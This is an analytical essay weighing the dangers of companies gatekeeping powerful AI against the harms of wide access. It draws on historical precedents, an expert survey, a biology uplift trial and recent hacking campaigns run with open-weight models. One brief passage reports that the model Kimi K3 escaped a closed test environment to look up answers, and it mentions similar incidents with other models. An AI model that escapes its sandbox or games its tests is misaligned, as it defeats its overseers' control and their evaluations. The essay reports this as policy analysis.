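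The people the East India Company taxed had no way to restrain it. When drought led to famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the Company kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal soon afterwards, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, yet the Company collected more in 1771 than in 1768 because collection had been "violently kept up to its former standard". Historians dispute the death toll, and nobody knows how many would have died under another ruler, so the famine is better evidence of what unaccountable power allows than of how much harm the Company caused overall.

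Parliament took control in stages:

| Year | What Parliament did | Years since the Company gained its tax powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta | 8 |
| 1784 | Put a government board in charge of the Company's political decisions | 19 |
| 1813 | Opened most trade with India to other British merchants | 48 |
| 1833 | Ended the Company's trading but left it governing | 68 |
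| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown | 93 |

Many members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company, and they acted in 1773 only after it had nearly gone bankrupt and asked for a loan. Later, Parliament could set new conditions each time the Company's charter was renewed, normally every 20 years. It ended the Company's rule in India after a huge rebellion in 1857. AI companies have no charters that expire, so a government that wanted similar influence would have to create it, perhaps by issuing licences that expire.

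The East India Company shows that a business can come to rule millions of people. But it did this abroad, while the Mughal empire was falling apart, and with the British government's permission. Parliament could always pass a law against it. The Company's military advantage did not last. The Indian state of Mysore acquired similar weapons and training, and in 1780 destroyed a Company force at Pollilur. After that, the Company relied heavily on having more money and credit than its enemies.

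The precedent is therefore more worrying for a poor country with weak institutions than for the United States. It is also a reason for caution about handing a company's power to a state, because Indians had no more say under the Crown than under the Company, and British rule lasted until 1947.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army depends on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate and to operate drones. Musk refused a Ukrainian request to enable coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The Ukrainians had mistakenly thought coverage there was already on. The best-known version of the story, published in 2023 by Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, wrongly said that Musk had switched coverage off to stop the attack. Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access* describes Isaacson's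 correction.

Fortune (2023) reports that Isaacson had also thought Musk made this policy on the night of the attack, but Musk told him it was older. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Declining to extend a service for an attack is easier to defend than cutting it off during one.

A later report is closer to the original story. According to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025), Reuters reported that Musk had ordered staff to cut Starlink service over parts of Ukraine in September 2022, as the Ukrainian army was retaking territory. Brovko's article *Reuters*, for the Ukrainian site Babel, says that engineers switched off at least a hundred terminals, disrupting a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav. The claim that Musk gave the order comes from three unnamed people,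 according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Ukraine recaptured the area that November, so the order, if Musk gave it, may have delayed the advance without changing its result.

SpaceX has also used its control to help Ukraine. In February 2026, it worked with the Ukrainian government on a list of approved terminals and blocked the rest. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026), in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*, report that this cut off Russian troops, who had been using Starlink despite American sanctions, including on attack drones. It also disconnected some Ukrainian units. A Ukrainian adviser called the loss a catastrophe for Russia, but officers who spoke to the Kyiv Independent disagreed about the effect. One said Russian assaults had slowed, another had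 noticed no change, and a drone operator expected the benefit to last only a few weeks.

In October 2026, Ukraine again had reason to complain about Starlink. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) quotes a presidential adviser and a former defence ministry adviser who said the company had limited terminals at the front, which slowed the drones that used them. The US government also has a say in where Ukraine uses Starlink. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that President Zelenskyy said his defence ministry had asked for American approval, and for more than $1 billion, to use the service there. Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, did not expect a quick settlement.

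Starlink is the closest of these cases to commercial AI, because the customer rents a service that its owner can limit from another continent and that an army at war can't easily replace. Musk may have been right to fear a wider war in 2022, but Ukrainians could not vote on his decisions or appeal them. Nobody has measured how much those decisions affected the fighting. His control of the service gave him influence over one part of the war, but not control of the Ukrainian state.

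### When restricting access saved lives

The best-measured success of restricting a technology is the Sri Lankan government's control of pesticides. In 1995, the country had one of the world's highest suicide rates, about 47 per 100,000 people a year, and many of those who died had swallowed pesticides. The government restricted the most toxic products that year and another in 1998. By 2005 the suicide rate had halved. *The Impact of Pesticide Regulations on Suicide in Sri Lanka* (Gunnell et al., 2007) reported 19,769 fewer suicides in the ten years after 1995 than in the ten years before. The falls coincided with the restrictions, and trends in unemployment, divorce, alcohol misuse and the civil war did not seem to explain them.

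This is strong evidence that people who lose one dangerous tool don't always find another just as deadly, though a before-and-after comparison in one country can't rule out every other cause. The evidence applies only partly to AI, because a person in a crisis may act on impulse with whatever is at hand, while a criminal gang that can't use one model has time to look for another. The government also restricted the products for everybody, so no company could choose favoured customers.

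The smallpox virus is closer to the dangers people fear from AI. In 1978, a woman in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that probably came from a university laboratory, after vaccination had ended the natural spread of the disease. The World Health Organization persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by 1984 only one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union officially kept the virus. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since. Nobody can count the accidents this consolidation prevented, but it left fewer laboratories where one could happen.

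However, the Soviet Union, one of the two gatekeepers, was secretly making the virus into a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after he emigrated that the programme had produced smallpox by the ton. So the restriction probably made accidents and theft less likely, but it left the virus with a government that was preparing to use it for mass killing. The Soviet Union never used it that way, and it had started the programme before the number of laboratories with the virus fell.

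### Which claims the cases support

States or international bodies imposed the restrictions on pesticides and smallpox. The closest private example is Starlink's list of approved terminals, but SpaceX drew it up with a government, and its effect is disputed. The historical evidence that restricting access can work is therefore stronger than the evidence that a company should be in charge of the restrictions.

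The case against private control is strongest on research and accountability. Celera and Bell slowed down people who wanted to build on their work, and the East India Company and SpaceX made decisions about other people's lives that those people could not challenge. But these cases don't show that a private monopoly over a dangerous technology does more harm than letting everyone have it. Testing that would require a technology that was very dangerous if it spread and that a single company controlled. Gene sequences and telephone patents were mostly harmless whoever had them, so studies of them can show the harm restriction did but not whether restriction can prevent a disaster. Nuclear weapons were plainly dangerous, but governments took control of them from the start, so no company had the chance to control access.

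## How the dangers of gatekeeping and of wide access compare

No company has ever had sole control of a technology that would be very dangerous if it spread, so history can't show whether gatekeeping is a greater risk than the direct harms of wide access. Arguments on either side have to rely on expert judgement, recent experience with AI and assumptions about how bad each outcome would be.

### What 272 experts estimated

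Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared the two dangers on one scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 AI experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would take no new precautions against AI risks, and then assuming that companies and governments would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

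| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with precautions | Experts who put it in their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | Not among the five most chosen |

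"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether they cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" covers developers or states rushing out unsafe systems to beat one another.

The last column is useful because every expert could choose from all 24 risks, including ones outside their own field. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5% of the lists. Power centralisation appeared in almost twice as many, and only weapons and cyberattacks appeared in more. People who study AI risk evidently don't regard concentrated power as a fringe concern.

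### Why these figures don't settle the matter

The estimates for power centralisation and for weapons and cyberattacks are only three points apart, and their intervals overlap almost completely. The intervals cover only how much the averages might change with a different panel of similar experts, not the possibility that the whole field is wrong.

The definition of power centralisation is much broader than private gatekeeping, covering AI-driven concentration of power and resources in any group and the resulting inequality. An expert who expected a government to crush dissent with AI would have given a high figure, and one who expected AI to make a few investors extremely rich might have done the same. Neither outcome requires a company to refuse anyone access. The chance of a catastrophe from private gatekeeping alone must therefore be lower than 18%, perhaps much lower.

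Direct harms, by contrast, are spread over several categories. An AI-assisted biological weapon could belong to two of them, so adding 21.5% to 21.0% would count some catastrophes twice. But the chance of some direct catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance of the most likely kind. Taken at face value, the panel's estimates imply that a direct catastrophe by 2030 is more likely than one caused by gatekeeping.

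That still doesn't refute the strong claim, because the catastrophes may not be equally bad. The scale put "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level as a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might belong nearer to 100 million. Lock-in could then be the greater risk even if it is much less likely. Five years is also a short time to build up power that nobody can remove.

All these numbers are opinions about events that have no track record. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures like this, because they didn't ask the experts for a joint probability and the catastrophes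 are likely to be correlated. Even so, such a high result may mean that some estimates are too high. The order of the risks would stay the same if every expert exaggerated equally, but nobody knows whether specialists in weapons exaggerate more than specialists in power.

### What AI did for 153 novices in a laboratory

Experiments can test at least one part of the comparison, namely how much harm a gatekeeper prevents by refusing to help dangerous people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The participants attempted tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random draw allowed 76 of them to use the internet but no AI, and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models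 ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial measured how much the models could help people, not how well their safeguards worked.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). AI did help with parts of the work. Among people with AI, 69% kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, though that difference could be chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

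Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence that AI had no effect.

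On this evidence, a company that refused beginners' biology questions in the summer of 2025 prevented little harm. The result is much less reassuring about the far more capable models of late 2026. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. If AI helps experts more than beginners, the people a gatekeeper most needs to screen also look the most like legitimate customers.

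### Attacks with open-weight models since July 2026

Misuse is better documented in cybersecurity. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used a free hacking tool called Cairn against at least 19 organisations and broke into or took data from 10 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). They reached the records of more than a million members of an American teachers' union. The tool ran on the open-weight models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4, neither of which refused. The security researchers who found the campaign think one person or a small team ran it, often typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal.

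In October, a Chinese espionage group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days with a similar tool, ARTEX, which it ran mostly on DeepSeek. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine of the organisations.

People still did an important part of the work. Google's researchers had seen no evidence of hacking without a human in control, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a campaign in which every attack that DeepSeek ran by itself failed. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and got into three.

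These attacks did real damage but were nowhere near catastrophic, and the models behind them were weaker than Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in late July. Researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 by August, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. But it had been out for only a few weeks, and the researchers can't always tell which model an attacker used. So the autumn's attacks are evidence about open models in general, but little evidence about the decision to publish this one. A ban on Kimi K3 would have left the attackers with the models they were already using.

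Kimi K3 did cause one incident, in which it found a gap in a closed test environment, reached the internet and looked up the answers, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. The model harmed no outside system, unlike some of the American models in similar incidents.

Government testers in Britain and the United States found a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never took full control, while the leading American models did so on about 20 with their safeguards off. This gap is the best indication of what restricting access may have prevented. The autumn's attackers mostly relied on weak passwords and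 well-known flaws. With an unrestricted copy of a leading American model, they might have been able to attack organisations that had taken every proper precaution.

Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent all misuse. The national security publication Lawfare describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to help break into at least 14 companies. But a company that runs its own model can watch for such customers and cut them off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud and biology. By contrast, when the developer of ARTEX withdrew the tool in October because criminals and spies were misusing it, copies kept circulating.

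### What Moonshot removed from its next model

Moonshot tried a middle course with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November. It removed material about hacking from the model's training but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that this lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. Removing skills during training makes sense for an open model because anyone who downloads the weights can strip out filters added afterwards, as The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out.

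Removing the knowledge had a modest effect. The Next Web put the previous model's score at 33%, so the new one gained 48 points with the removal and would have gained 57.5 without it. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone with enough money and expertise could also train the missing knowledge back in.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so the company can publish more dangerous models as its closed competitors improve. On Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome's flaws. The leading American models averaged 76.2 in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the two results are comparable, anyone with suitable hardware can now run a model about as good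 at this task as the ones that far outperformed Kimi K3 four months earlier. The fact that open models had done little harm up to the autumn is therefore a poor guide to how much they will do in the next year.

### When wide access helps defenders

Supporters of open models say that when everyone has the same tools, defenders gain more than attackers. That depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find and how many people each fix protects.

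The case for openness is strongest for software with an active maintainer. The maintainer knows the code, can change it and can send one repair to millions of users, while an attacker has to find and use a flaw before it is repaired. Moonshot argues that open models also let organisations inspect old systems that get little attention, and Lawfare reports that researchers are getting better at using these models to find flaws.

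Attackers do better where repairs are slow. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Sysdig, who say AI agents make it "effectively free" to try every old flaw against every neglected system. A clinic with a ten-year-old server used to be fairly safe because no skilled hacker would spend an afternoon on it, but it loses that protection when an AI agent can attempt the attack for almost nothing.

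The order in which people get a model also matters. Suppose a new model lets defenders find a flaw in five days and write a patch in another 14. Attackers with the same model need ten days to find the flaw and build an attack. A bank installs the patch immediately, and a clinic takes 60 days.

| Defenders' head start | Days the bank is exposed | Days the clinic is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 69 |
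| 30 days | 0 | 39 |
| 90 days | 0 | 0 |

These figures are invented, and they understate the clinic's risk, because attackers can study a published patch with weaker tools. But they show why a short restriction can achieve a lot and why extending it achieves less and less. Once the clinic has installed the patch, keeping the model from the public gives no further protection against that flaw, while the company still decides who may use the model. In cybersecurity, the argument for a head start therefore supports only a restriction that expires, though each new model may find new flaws and justify another restriction.

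Biology is different because, as Amodei argues, protecting the public from a new virus could take years. A head start of a few months would barely help. If a model could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, wide access would favour attackers for years, and a lasting restriction would be much easier to justify.

### When a careful gatekeeper is worth having

A careful gatekeeper is worth having if

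*fall in expected direct harm* > *added expected harm from abuse of its power*.

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it is. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a direct catastrophe without the gatekeeper and *p*₁ the chance with it. Let *q* be the added chance that the gatekeeper catastrophically abuses its power, and let *r* be how bad that would be compared with a direct catastrophe. The gatekeeper is then worth having if

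*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *q* × *r*, or *q* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / *r*.

Suppose it would cut the chance of a direct catastrophe from 20% to 12%, a fall of eight percentage points.

| How bad abuse would be, compared with a direct catastrophe | The gatekeeper is worth having if the added chance of abuse is below |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 16% |
| Equally bad | 8% |
| Twice as bad | 4% |

The everyday harms of gatekeeping also count against it. If blocked research, lost customers and undefended clinics together did as much harm as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of direct catastrophe, the limit for equally bad outcomes would fall from 8% to 7%.

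The inequality compares changes in risk, while the strong claim compares totals, so someone can reject the strong claim and still oppose a gatekeeper, or accept it and still support one. If restriction cut the direct risk only from 20% to 19% and added a 3% chance of abuse, gatekeeping would be much the smaller danger but still not worth having. If it cut the direct risk from 20% to 2% and added a 5% chance of abuse, gatekeeping would be the greater remaining danger but well worth having.

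The answer also depends on what would happen otherwise. Here are four arrangements, with invented figures and equally bad outcomes:

| Who controls access | Direct catastrophe | Abuse of power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| A careless company | 18% | 10% | 28% |
| A careful company | 12% | 5% | 17% |
| A careful company with strong outside checks | 13% | 1% | 14% |

The careful company is safer than open access because it removes eight points of direct risk and adds five of abuse. It is also safer than the careless company on both counts, which is the comparison its defenders usually make. It is less safe than the same company under outside checks, which slightly weaken its protection but remove most of the danger of abuse. Much of the argument about gatekeepers is between people who are thinking of different rows of this table.

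None of the evidence gives real values for these probabilities. The biology trial suggests that restricting access prevented little harm by beginners in 2025, while the hacking tests suggest that it could now prevent a lot of harm in cybersecurity. Restriction also lowers the direct risk only temporarily if an open model catches up within months. A company's exclusive power would normally end at the same time, unless it had used those months to make its position permanent.

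### Disasters people can recover from

Whether the harm is permanent probably affects the comparison more than anything else. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish catastrophes, even civilisation-scale ones, from outcomes that rule out recovery. They count three such outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any realistic way to regain influence over their future. Disempowerment could happen while people remained alive and even prosperous.

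Wide access and gatekeeping can each cause both recoverable and permanent harm. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals for a month would be terrible, but people would repair the computers. Most countries could rebuild after a pandemic that killed tens of millions. Humanity might never recover from misaligned AI that escaped its control, and it could not recover from extinction. A court or a new rival could end the harm done by a company that overcharged customers or shut out competitors, but a company that took over a state and ran it with obedient machines might never have to give up power.

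A small chance that a disaster will be permanent can outweigh all the other factors in the calculation. Suppose a permanent disaster is 100 times as bad as one that people recover from. If 10% of abuses of power would be permanent, the average abuse would be as bad as 10.9 recoverable disasters (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100). If only 1% of direct catastrophes would be permanent, the average one would be as bad as 1.99. Abuse would then be about 5.5 times as bad as a direct catastrophe, and the gatekeeper in the example would be worth having only if it added less than about 1.5% to the chance of abuse. If the two percentages were swapped, that limit would be about 44%.

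Two people could agree about what is likely to happen by 2030 and still disagree about whether gatekeeping or wide access is more dangerous, because they disagree about which kind of disaster would last. Those who think concentrated power is worse expect that an automated state could outlive its founder because it would not depend on people's cooperation. Those who fear direct harms more can reply that people living under a bad government might one day remove it, while extinction would leave no one to recover.

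Sienicki and Sienicki's distinctions also set a high standard of proof for both sides. Handing important decisions to AI, or to the company that runs it, is not permanent disempowerment while people can still take those decisions back or replace the system. Anyone arguing that AI could cause human extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the disaster or survive it. The documented harms on either side, such as a stolen membership list or a closed account, fall far short of that standard.

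### How each danger feeds the other

Each danger can make the other more likely, although the calculation so far has treated them as separate. A serious attack would increase support for emergency controls, which might outlast the emergency. Even Kimi K3's harmless escape from its test environment added to calls for tighter rules on open models. Business Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the American government to consider restricting open models trained without permission on answers from other companies' models. Such rules might be sensible, but they would also protect the companies that asked for them.

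Suppose a quarter of direct catastrophes would lead to a lasting seizure of power in response. Under open access, a 20% chance of catastrophe would then bring a 5% chance of such a seizure. With the gatekeeper, a 12% chance of catastrophe would bring a 3% chance. People who fear concentrated power therefore also have a reason to want fewer disasters. Because the gatekeeper would lower the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points and the risk of a seizure in response by two, it could add up to 10 percentage points of abuse risk itself before it did more harm than good.

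Gatekeeping can also increase direct harm. In the race model, developers who fear what a winner might do take fewer precautions, and countries that expect to be cut off have more reason to build or support their own models. If these reactions raised the direct risk with the gatekeeper from 12% to 15%, the limit in the original example would fall from 8% to 5%.

Better defences reduce the need for a gatekeeper. The researchers who studied the Cairn attacks said that patching, better control of passwords and accounts, and exposing fewer systems to the internet still work, because AI has made attacks more numerous but not more complex. Suppose these measures cut the risk of direct catastrophe from 20% to 14% under open access, and from 12% to 10% with a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper would then be worth having only if its added chance of abuse was below 4%.
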